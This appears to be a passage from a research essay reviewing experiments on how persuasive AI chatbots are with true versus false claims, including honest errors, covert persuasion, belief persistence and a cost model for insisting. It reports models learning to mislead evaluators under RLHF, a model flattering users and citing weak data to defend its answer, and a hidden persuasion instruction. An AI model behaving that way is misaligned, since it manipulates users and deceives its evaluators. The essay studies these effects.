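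A wish to look sensible, however, would have affected the two groups differently. It would discourage people from posting in support of a conspiracy theory and encourage them to post against one, whatever the researchers seemed to want. People also want to look sensible on real social media, but that wish may be weaker among friends who share the theory or on an anonymous account. For ethical reasons, nobody published the posts, so the threefold difference is in people's intentions to post.

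### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Quiz questions have known answers, so researchers don't have to decide which conspiracy theories are false. In the quiz experiment with paid human persuaders, a person or a model chatted with quiz-takers and steered them toward a right or wrong answer. Quiz-takers earned more for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad arguments.

People whom the model steered toward right answers scored about 12 percentage points higher than people who answered alone, and those it steered toward wrong answers scored about 15 points lower. Human persuaders raised or lowered accuracy by about 8 points.

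Those numbers, which seem to favour falsehood, depend on how much people already knew. If quiz-takers would have answered 70 of 100 questions correctly by themselves, the model could raise their score only on the other 30. It would then have corrected 12 of those 30 mistakes, or 40%, but spoiled only 15 of the 70 correct answers, or 21%. By this measure, the model was considerably more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

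Truth's advantage in the quiz probably came more from what listeners already knew than from the arguments. People who knew an answer had a reason to resist a false argument, just as readers in Anthropic's experiment hardly changed their minds when a model disputed the freezing point of water. People who were guessing had no such reason, and everyone in the conspiracy experiments was undecided. This may be why truth seems to do better in the quiz than in the average results on conspiracy theories.

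### Can listeners tell?

In the contests with debaters and canvassers, participants were barely more suspicious of persuaders who made more inaccurate claims, which suggests that they had trouble detecting false claims during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them how far they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, so the inaccurate share accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in suspicion.

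Inaccurate and accurate claims were also equally associated with people's feeling that they had learned a lot, and similarly associated with how far their views moved. Mistakes by the automated fact-checker would make any real link look weaker, so the true correlation is probably somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher for suspicion to protect people much. People had no time set aside to check the AI's many claims.

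When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, they found that people who trusted AI more were persuaded more, whether it argued for a true conclusion or a false one. Trusting users therefore benefit only if the model is usually right. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

Participants' ratings of the AI are harder to interpret, because the paper contradicts itself. In the first experiment, people rated the promoting model's arguments as slightly stronger than the debunking model's (4.1 versus 3.8 on a five-point scale). They also rated the promoting model as more collaborative and said they learned more new information from it. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after promotion. The second experiment had similar results. But the paper also reports an analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model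 followed its instructions, where people rated the debunking model 0.23 SDs higher.

The first two experiments supplied nearly half of the participants and favoured the promoting model by roughly a quarter of an SD, averaged over the four ratings. For the pooled figure to be right as well, the last two experiments would have had to favour the debunking model by around 0.7 SDs. That is possible, since those two used different instructions and newer models. But the paper's discussion describes the promoting model as the better rated one, so the pooled figure may have the wrong sign. Until someone resolves this, the ratings are not good evidence that people prefer a model that argues for the truth.

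### The size of the truth advantage

The first two conspiracy experiments give the most precise estimate for average belief. When their results are weighted by precision, promoting a conspiracy theory moved belief 0.4 points more than debunking it, with a plausible range from about 2 points more to about 1.5 points less. True arguments are therefore unlikely to have an advantage of even 3 points when undecided people talk with a model that may invent evidence.

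Velez and colleagues cite a pooled estimate from the *AI Trials Observatory* (November 2026), a regularly updated review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SDs. A review of many trials is a better basis than one team's experiments, but this estimate covers only debunking, so we can't use it to judge whether promotion works as well. Nor should it be compared with the 1.18 SDs by which promotion raised belief in the first conspiracy experiment. That figure is high partly because the undecided participants' ratings were close together.

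How much the truth advantage helps depends on the harm. Truth has a substantial advantage in what people say they would post, which should slow the spread of a false rumour. The tenant's loss depends on her private beliefs, where the advantage is close to zero when the model can invent evidence and about 3 points when it has to be accurate. For an honestly mistaken chatbot, the advantage is probably in between.

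With a starting rating of 35, she would have counted as undecided in these experiments. Her 45-point rise would have been unusual, since fewer than one in ten people moved by 40 points or more when GPT-4o argued for a theory in the first experiment. But a rise of 16 points, about the average when Gemini argued for a theory, would take her to 51, and that could also be enough to make her miss the deadline.

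## What happens when the model is honestly mistaken?

In the conspiracy and quiz experiments, models argued for false conclusions because researchers had told them to. Researchers measure the damage done by an assistant's ordinary mistakes by comparing how often people get an answer right with an AI that is right, with an AI that is wrong, and with no AI.

In the two clearest comparisons, correct help raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points and incorrect help lowered it by about 14. People accepted most of the wrong answers. Some were a model's own mistakes, but in other experiments researchers planted the wrong answers.

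### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used genuine mistakes made by GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. They gave the model passages from Wikipedia and had it judge 200 claims, explaining each verdict in a short paragraph. Half of the claims were false, and the people who wrote the claims had tried to make them all hard to judge. The model's verdict was right for 78% of the claims and wrong for the other 22%.

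Eighty people, in five groups of 16, then each judged 20 claims true or false. When ChatGPT's explanation was right, its readers judged 87% of claims correctly, compared with 61% for people without help. When it was wrong, they judged 35% correctly, compared with 49% for people without help. The other 65% of the time, readers of a wrong explanation agreed with ChatGPT. They agreed with 87% of its right verdicts, so they could tell right verdicts from wrong ones only to a limited extent.

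Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted the explanation. People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called one claim false, then confirmed that the man in question had died in Massachusetts and been taken to a New York cemetery, as the claim said. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would remove the clue that people used most.

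Another group read ten Wikipedia passages and no explanation. Their overall accuracy was about the same (73%, compared with 74% for readers of explanations), but they got 54% right on the claims that ChatGPT had misjudged. They also took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for readers of explanations. People given both the passages and the explanation got 43% right on the misjudged claims, which was not a significant improvement on the explanation alone.

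A fifth group read one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false. Their accuracy was 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had misjudged, but only 73% on the others. Showing both sides protected people from ChatGPT's mistakes but reduced the benefit when it was right. All of these figures are imprecise, because each person saw only about four claims that ChatGPT had got wrong.

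### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran larger experiments with a newer model, GPT-4o. Participants worked on seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult the model as much as they liked. A hidden prompt determined whether the model gave the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way. The researchers planted the errors, but participants had an ordinary reason to ask for help and could ignore the reply.

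In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the model solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These averages include the many puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so the effect on those who consulted the model was probably larger. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong.

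Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. The results clearly show that people adopted the answers, but they are weaker evidence that people did so with little scrutiny, because someone could think hard about a wrong explanation and still find it convincing. The planted answers were also mistakes people tend to make unaided, so some participants who seemed to follow the model might have reached the same answer on their own.

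Access to the model also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without AI. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also solved more puzzles without help, which changes how much the wrong advice hurt their performance.

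| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Wrong help lowered the first group's score by about 12 points and the second's by about 19. The difference could be chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without AI. But there is no sign that greater care reduced the loss. People who were trying harder had more right answers to lose, and less to gain when the AI was right.

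### True and false headlines

In some settings, an AI's mistakes do more harm than its correct answers do good. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw ChatGPT's fact-check of each headline. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and expressed uncertainty about the other two. It did much worse on the true ones, confirming three, calling four false and expressing uncertainty about 13.

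DeVerna and colleagues found that participants who saw ChatGPT's verdicts were 13 percentage points less likely than the control group to believe the four true headlines it had called false. Where ChatGPT was right, participants' beliefs were not significantly more accurate, although participants were 11 points more willing to share the true headlines it had confirmed. Overall, its fact-checks did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

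Fact-checks written by people improved that ability by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in true headlines. This helps explain ChatGPT's failure. ChatGPT was accurate about the false headlines, but there was apparently little room to reduce belief in them and more room to increase belief in the true ones, which it usually got wrong or was unsure about.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how much more convincing a wrong verdict is when an AI explains it. They had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for false statements. GPT-3 was instructed to argue for these falsehoods, but the 1,192 participants did not know that half of the AI's verdicts would be wrong. Some saw only a verdict, and others also saw an explanation. The table gives average belief afterwards, from 1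 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), as implied by the published statistical model.

| Statement and AI's verdict | Headline, verdict only | Headline, with explanation | Trivia, verdict only | Trivia, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, AI says true | 3.62 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| True, AI says false | 2.61 | 2.36 | 2.43 | 2.25 |
| False, AI says false | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.29 | 2.27 |
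| False, AI says true | 2.39 | 2.64 | 3.48 | 3.47 |

When the AI gave wrong verdicts on headlines without explaining them, people still found the true headlines slightly more believable than the false ones. When it also explained its wrong verdicts, people found the false headlines more believable. On trivia, explanations made no significant difference, because the verdict alone was enough to change people's minds. People believed false trivia almost as much as true trivia when the AI called it true.

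Most tenants have no prior opinion about an appeal deadline, so it is more like trivia than a political headline. Many would probably accept a wrong deadline without an explanation. This tenant needed an argument only because her neighbour's experience gave her a reason to doubt the chatbot's answer.

Danry and colleagues also found that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest this is because falsehoods are more novel and emotional. A simpler reason is that people's first ratings were already partly right, so honest explanations had less to change. The conspiracy experiments avoided this problem by starting with undecided people, and there the arguments for and against the conspiracies were about equally persuasive.

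False headlines were less believable when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. But people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to be deceived by a misleading explanation of it. The experiment did not test how much people actually knew.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Doctors can check a diagnosis against their training, so they should be harder to mislead than a tenant. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

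Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9%, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the recommendations in the second group contained errors, so if those cases account for the whole gap, the difference on them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the AI. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice.

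Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

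Researchers planted the errors in both of those experiments. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, instead used errors that GPT-4 made on its own. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans, and compared three forms of AI advice with no advice. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong in 20% to 35% of cases, depending on the format, so these gains combine the effects of correct and incorrect advice.

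When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, while those who saw a list of diagnoses gave its first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch errors. But radiologists who saw little or no explanation followed wrong diagnoses only 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning may not be why the first group made fewer errors than the group that saw a list. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases where it was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

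### Comparing the gain with the loss

Three of the experiments had a separate group without AI and reported results for right and wrong answers separately.

| Experiment | Source of the wrong answers | Gain when the AI was right | Loss when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | the model's own mistakes | 26 points | 14 points |
| DeVerna and colleagues | the model's own mistakes | no significant gain in belief | 13 points |
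| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | a hidden prompt | 25 points | 14 points |

The losses look similar partly by coincidence, since they come from different tasks. They also depend on how many questions people would otherwise have got right. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, right explanations prevented about two thirds of the mistakes people would otherwise have made, while wrong ones made people miss 29% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the figures were 46% and 31%. By this measure, right answers were more persuasive than wrong ones in both experiments, as they were in the earlier quiz experiment.

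A likely reason is that people could check some of the answers. Someone who reads the correct solution to a puzzle can follow the steps and see that it works. The tenant can't check the model's answer unless she finds the housing rule herself, so her case may be closer to the conspiracy experiments, where truth had almost no advantage.

### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

A model's mistakes would do less harm if it sounded doubtful when it was likely to be wrong. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is, or sounds, and how often it is right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that many familiar failures are failures of calibration, such as GPT-4o's confident answer that "strawberry" contains two Rs. Anyone can catch that mistake by counting, but a confident wrong answer about an appeal deadline looks the same as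 a correct one.

Good calibration alone would not solve the problem. A model that was 75% sure of every answer, and right three quarters of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not show which answers were wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones discrimination. Researchers often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In published tests on realistic factual questions, models mostly get between 0.70 and 0.85.

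In one example from the paper, a model could cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. Most leading models therefore seldom decline to answer, and according to the paper, they give false answers at a high rate as a result.

Users may also miss warnings that the model could have given. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers after reading an explanation. People's confidence generally tracked the models' accuracy less well than the models' own confidence did. The gap narrowed substantially for all three models when the researchers chose the type of explanation based on the model's confidence. The models' usual explanations evidently did not convey useful information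 about their reliability.

Expressing doubt can also make people more likely to believe something false. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, people who saw its reply were 9 points more likely to believe the headline than people who saw no fact-check. Its uncertain replies often said that the event was possible but that it had no information on it, and some readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. This result comes from only two headlines, but it suggests that "it is possible that you have two months" would be a poor warning for the tenant, who needs to hear that the deadline could be shorter.

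### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the replies people prefer, so it could also reward wrong answers with good explanations. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on reading questions and programming tasks. With an imperfect reward, the models learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and make wrong answers more convincing, though these were still honest errors.

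The researchers also tried a perfect reward, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the models' explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators marked themselves as unsure.

Those models are now old, but the later UK study of 19 models had a similar result. Choosing replies for their persuasive effect made open models slightly less accurate. Because the replies were chosen for persuasion and not for users' preferences, this doesn't show that ordinary training on those preferences has the same effect today.

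### Does insisting mean that the model is right?

None of these experiments measured what happens when a user objects and a mistaken assistant insists. Most used fixed text, so participants could not argue back. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants could keep talking to GPT-4o, but the main results record whether they followed its answer, not how it responded to objections. The effect of insisting on an honest error therefore has to be inferred from these experiments and from those in which models were instructed to argue.

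A tenant whose chatbot insists on an answer might take that insistence as a sign that the answer is right. This would be reasonable if models insisted more on right answers than on wrong ones. If a model insists only when it is confident, the discrimination scores allow a rough estimate of how informative its insistence would be.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 750 of them right, and has a discrimination score of 0.8. Suppose also that users dispute 13% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones, the rates at which people disagreed with ChatGPT in the experiment by Si and colleagues. The model insists whenever its confidence reaches a threshold that 80% of its right answers meet. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, about 36% of its wrong answers meet the threshold too.

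| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 750 | 250 | 75% |
| Answers that users dispute | 98 | 88 | 53% |
| Disputed answers on which the model insists | 78 | 32 | 71% |

Insisting is a useful sign in this example, since it raises the chance that a disputed answer is right from 53% to 71%. But the model is still wrong nearly three in ten times when it insists. It is also less reliable in those cases than overall, because users dispute wrong answers more often than right ones.

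The calculation assumes that the model's confidence is unrelated to whether the user objects, but a question that is hard for the model may be hard for the user too. The model's firmness may also have little to do with its confidence. A model trained to please might yield even when it is right, and one told to defend its answers might insist on all of them. The user would then learn nothing from its insistence, and disputed answers would still be right only 53% of the time.

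By the end of her conversation, the tenant rated the two-month deadline at 80 out of 100. With a chatbot like the one in the example, her rating would be somewhat too high even if the chatbot insisted only when confident, and much too high if it always insisted.

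## How much of the effect lasts and reaches ordinary use?

The tenant rated the two-month deadline at 80 at the end of her conversation, but she didn't file her appeal until the sixth week. Most persuasion experiments measure beliefs within minutes of the conversation, so they can't show whether a change lasts that long. They also pay people to have the conversation, so they don't show how often one would happen in ordinary use. Several follow-up surveys and one large field experiment help answer these questions. In nearly all of this research, researchers told the model what to argue, so the results are only indirect evidence about honest errors.

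### Weeks and months later

The original debunking experiments had the most durable effect, with no significant loss after two months. Political opinions returned toward their starting point much sooner. In the 19-model UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues also followed up the contests between AI and skilled human persuaders, with 2,782 people rating the policy positions again 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

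Velez and colleagues tracked the decline more closely in a pilot for their field experiment. They paid 4,423 people to talk with a chatbot that either argued that social media is good for mental health or presented both sides. The one-sided version moved opinions 0.17 SDs further than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SDs, and after nine weeks it was no longer detectable.

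| Persuader and subject | Time since the conversation | Effect at first | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, against a conspiracy theory | 2 months | 12 to 17 points | no significant loss |
| AI, for a policy (UK study) | 1 month | about 10 points | 36% to 42% |
| AI, for a policy (contests) | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 14% (1.9 points) |
| People, for a policy (contests) | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 5% (0.4 points) |
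| AI, in favour of social media | 9 weeks | 0.17 SDs | 16% (0.03 SDs) |

In the contests, the AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points is statistically significant (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), but the human persuaders' remaining effect of 0.4 points is not. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to be less stable, and the AI's long, instant replies left little time for scrutiny. They found no sign that it faded faster, but the human figure is too uncertain to show that the AI's effect lasts longer.

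The effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, as it did in the first month of the UK study, about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. In the contests, 14% of the effect remained. That figure is an average, so it can't show whether everyone kept a little of the change or a few people kept all of it.

Smaller studies have found lasting effects on other outcomes, but only over two weeks, which may be too short for much fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's effect on moral judgments was still present after two weeks in a sample of about 50. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that people kept most of a shift toward judging acts by their consequences, while a shift toward judging them by moral rules partly faded.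 In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 people, the effect on recognising the limits of their own knowledge was the same size after 14 days.

### Why some changes last longer

The timing of the follow-ups can't fully explain the difference, because debunking lost less in two months than policy arguments lost in one. The subjects also differ. Someone who changes their mind about a tax will keep hearing the other side from politicians and friends, whereas someone who learns why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong may never hear a good reply, and will find support for the correction if they look it up. The debunking model also addressed the reasons each person gave for their belief, so it may have removed their grounds for it. No experiment has varied these features separately to see which one makes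 an effect last.

The social media pilot is weak evidence that changes in factual beliefs last longer than changes in opinions. The one-sided chatbot made people less likely to think that scientists agree social media is harmful. Eight weeks later, a little over half of that effect remained, compared with about a third of the effect on all five questions combined. The difference could be due to chance, and the effect on the question about scientists was no longer significant a week later.

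A false belief might last as long as a true one if nothing contradicts it. The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories don't test this, because Costello and colleagues corrected the false beliefs afterwards, which reversed the effect. Leaving them uncorrected for two months would have been hard to justify.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once, but a company could try to influence them more subtly. In a field experiment published in November 2026, Velez and colleagues tested how well this would work.

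Researchers built a chatbot with web search and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could do so only where the subject came up naturally, at most once per conversation and in one or two sentences. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without that instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

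The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, which gave the hidden instruction a good chance of working. But over eight weeks the hidden instruction moved opinions by only 0.034 SDs (plausible range 0.000 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SDs. In a hypothetical yes-or-no vote on basic income, the hidden instruction would have gained about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the open conversation would have gained 21.

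One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had expected it to raise the subject with nearly everyone in the quiet group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third. They then added an economics story to all participants' daily news summaries and suggested economic topics on the home screen. By the end, the chatbot had still never mentioned basic income to 40% of the quiet group.

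Rare openings explain only part of the tenfold gap. People in the quiet group were about 51 percentage points more likely to hear the intended argument at least once because of the instruction, so the estimated effect on those who heard it for that reason is 0.068 SDs. That is twice the overall effect but a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but they were no more persuaded.

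The argument was probably too brief. In a typical conversation where the quiet chatbot brought up basic income, it wrote 54 words in sentences that named the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the effect may also have faded by the final survey. The effect was 0.099 SDs among people whose chats had offered an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, compared with 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. But people's own behaviour determined which group they were in, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

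Participants in the quiet group also became slightly suspicious. They rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group did on trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher on bias, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as other participants, but the researchers were paying everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, whereas ordinary users could switch to a competitor.

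A determined company might achieve more than this experiment did by training a model to persuade, making the chatbot argue at greater length or having it draw on biased sources, though users would be more likely to notice. The effect would probably be smaller on a more divisive issue. Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the quiet effect was so small, and therefore don't know how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

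### Has AI persuasion affected elections?

The field experiment supports Simon's argument that attention is the main limit on AI persuasion. A model can write messages for almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to reach voters. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. This saving is useful to a campaign but much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing.

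Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because adverts can't answer objections and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Republicans might also have done worse without the adverts.

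Even a very persuasive chatbot has little effect when few people reply to it. In one text-message campaign, according to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, or 170 of every 10,000. If one in 11 of those who replied changed their vote, as in the pro-Carney group of the Canadian experiment, the campaign would gain about 15 votes for every 10,000 people it targeted.

Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations that used ChatGPT, from countries such as Russia and China. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. But the report covers only operations OpenAI caught, and successful ones may be harder to catch.

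Linch agrees that AI has had less influence in the world than laboratory results suggest, but notes that some tests may understate what models can do. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers, below the 98th it reached in the undisclosed Reddit experiment. The two tests measured success differently, and the Reddit accounts used false identities, but people running a real influence campaign might do the same.

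In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that the small effect so far is a poor guide to what later models will do. They may become better than the best human persuaders, including at building relationships and leading movements, which short experiments hardly measure. This is a forecast, so the evidence from the midterms can't refute it. Linch also notes that industries that depend on persuasion have not adopted AI unusually fast, though one might expect them to if it were already more persuasive than their staff.

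People may also start more of these conversations themselves. According to Anthropic data cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These shares are tiny, but a company with many millions of users could still influence enough people to matter in a close election.

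### When the user asks the question

When the tenant asked her chatbot about her deadline, she chose the topic and wanted to hear the answer. The same is true of anyone who asks a medical, legal or financial question, so the limits on political persuasion protect people much less from a chatbot's mistaken advice.

In the field experiment, 4.5% of conversations were about everyday money and work, and another 1.8% were about economic problems. These conversations gave the quiet chatbot a chance to mention something else. But when a user asks about debt or rent, the answer is the main subject rather than a passing remark, and everyone who receives a wrong answer is exposed to it. Mistaken advice may therefore resemble the open conversation more than the quiet one, even though nobody has told the chatbot to persuade.

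A model may also argue back without such an instruction. MIT Sloan describes research in which professionals questioned a language model's answers and the model tried harder to persuade them. It praised their judgment, used "we" as if they were partners, and cited weakly supported data that fitted its original conclusion. This research doesn't show how much such replies change people's beliefs.

Fading would help the tenant only if it happened before she had to act. If her 45-point rise faded as fast as the changes in political opinion did in the UK study, her belief would still be between 51 and 54 after a month, when the real deadline passed. It might not fade at all if she had written the false date in her calendar. Someone who takes the wrong dose that evening has even less time for the belief to fade. A campaign needs its effect to last until election day, so fading limits political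 persuasion more than bad advice.

Repeated use may not teach people to catch mistakes. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a four-week study in which people judged whether information was true, first with an AI's help and then without it. Their accuracy on new items without the AI fell from week to week.

All this is an inference from experiments on other subjects, and the danger may be smaller. Most answers to everyday questions may be right, and the model may change its answer when a user objects. People can ask a friend or look up the rule before they act, especially when a lot of money is at stake. Honest errors also don't all push people in the same direction, so they are less likely than a hidden political instruction to shift public opinion.

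Researchers could test the inference without planting dangerous mistakes. Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so chance partly determines who gets a wrong one. With users' permission, researchers could find conversations about questions with known answers, such as appeal deadlines, and compare people who received right and wrong answers to the same question. They would need to correct any harmful errors as soon as they found them, so this would work best for conversations that had already led to a decision. They could record whether the user objected, whether the model insisted, and what the user believed and did afterwards. If most people with wrong answers had checked them elsewhere before acting, a mistaken model would do much less harm than the laboratory results suggest.

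## How does persuasive power change the expected cost of insisting?

When the tenant said she doubted the two-month deadline, her chatbot could have argued for its answer or dropped it. Arguing helps a user if the chatbot is right and harms her if it is wrong, but nobody in the conversation knows for certain whether it is right. To judge whether insisting is worthwhile, we need to compare the average gain and loss over many such disputes.

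If a model becomes twice as persuasive whether it is right or wrong, its arguing does twice as much harm and twice as much good, so the reliability it needs for insisting to be worthwhile stays the same. But a more persuasive model may differ in other ways, some of which make insisting less worthwhile.

### The value of insisting

The calculation uses five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the tenant's dispute |
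|---|---|---|
| q | chance that the model is right when the user disagrees with it | chance that the deadline really is two months |
| s_T | added chance that arguing wins the user over when the model is right | she accepts a true two-month deadline |
| s_F | added chance that arguing wins the user over when the model is wrong | she accepts a false two-month deadline |
| G | gain when the model corrects a mistaken user | she can prepare her appeal without rushing |
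| L | loss when the model talks a user into a false answer | she pays a year of higher rent |

Both s_T and s_F measure how much more often users accept an answer when the model argues for it than when it yields. If 30 in 100 users would accept a right answer after the model yielded, and 50 in 100 would accept it after the model argued, s_T is 0.2.

The model is right with probability q, and arguing then adds a chance s_T of the gain G. It is wrong with probability 1 − q, and arguing then adds a chance s_F of the loss L. On average, then:

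value of insisting = q·s_T·G − (1 − q)·s_F·L

Yielding has a value of zero because it is the baseline for everything else. Insisting is better when the gain is larger than the loss, which we can rearrange as:

q/(1 − q) > (s_F/s_T) × (L/G)

The left side is the odds that the model is right, so a q of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The break-even q is the value at which the two sides are equal.

q should be the model's accuracy in disputes, which is usually lower than its overall accuracy. In the earlier invented example, the model was right in 71% of the disputes where it insisted, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. If users are equally likely to accept right and wrong answers, insisting helps on balance only when a false conversion does less than about 2.4 times as much harm as a correction does good.

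### Doubling a model's persuasive power

All the figures in this example are assumed. A model is right in 90% of disputes, and a correction is worth 100. Whether the model is right or wrong, arguing wins over an extra 20% of users at first and an extra 40% later.

| Loss from a false conversion | s_T and s_F | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net value of insisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
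| 100 | 0.4 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 18 | 40 | −22 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 36 | 80 | −44 |

The larger loss could apply to the tenant's case if a year of higher rent costs 2,000 and an extra month to prepare is worth 100. If the less persuasive chatbot argues in 1,000 such disputes, there are 180 extra corrections, worth 18,000, and 20 extra missed deadlines, costing 40,000. The net loss is 22 per dispute.

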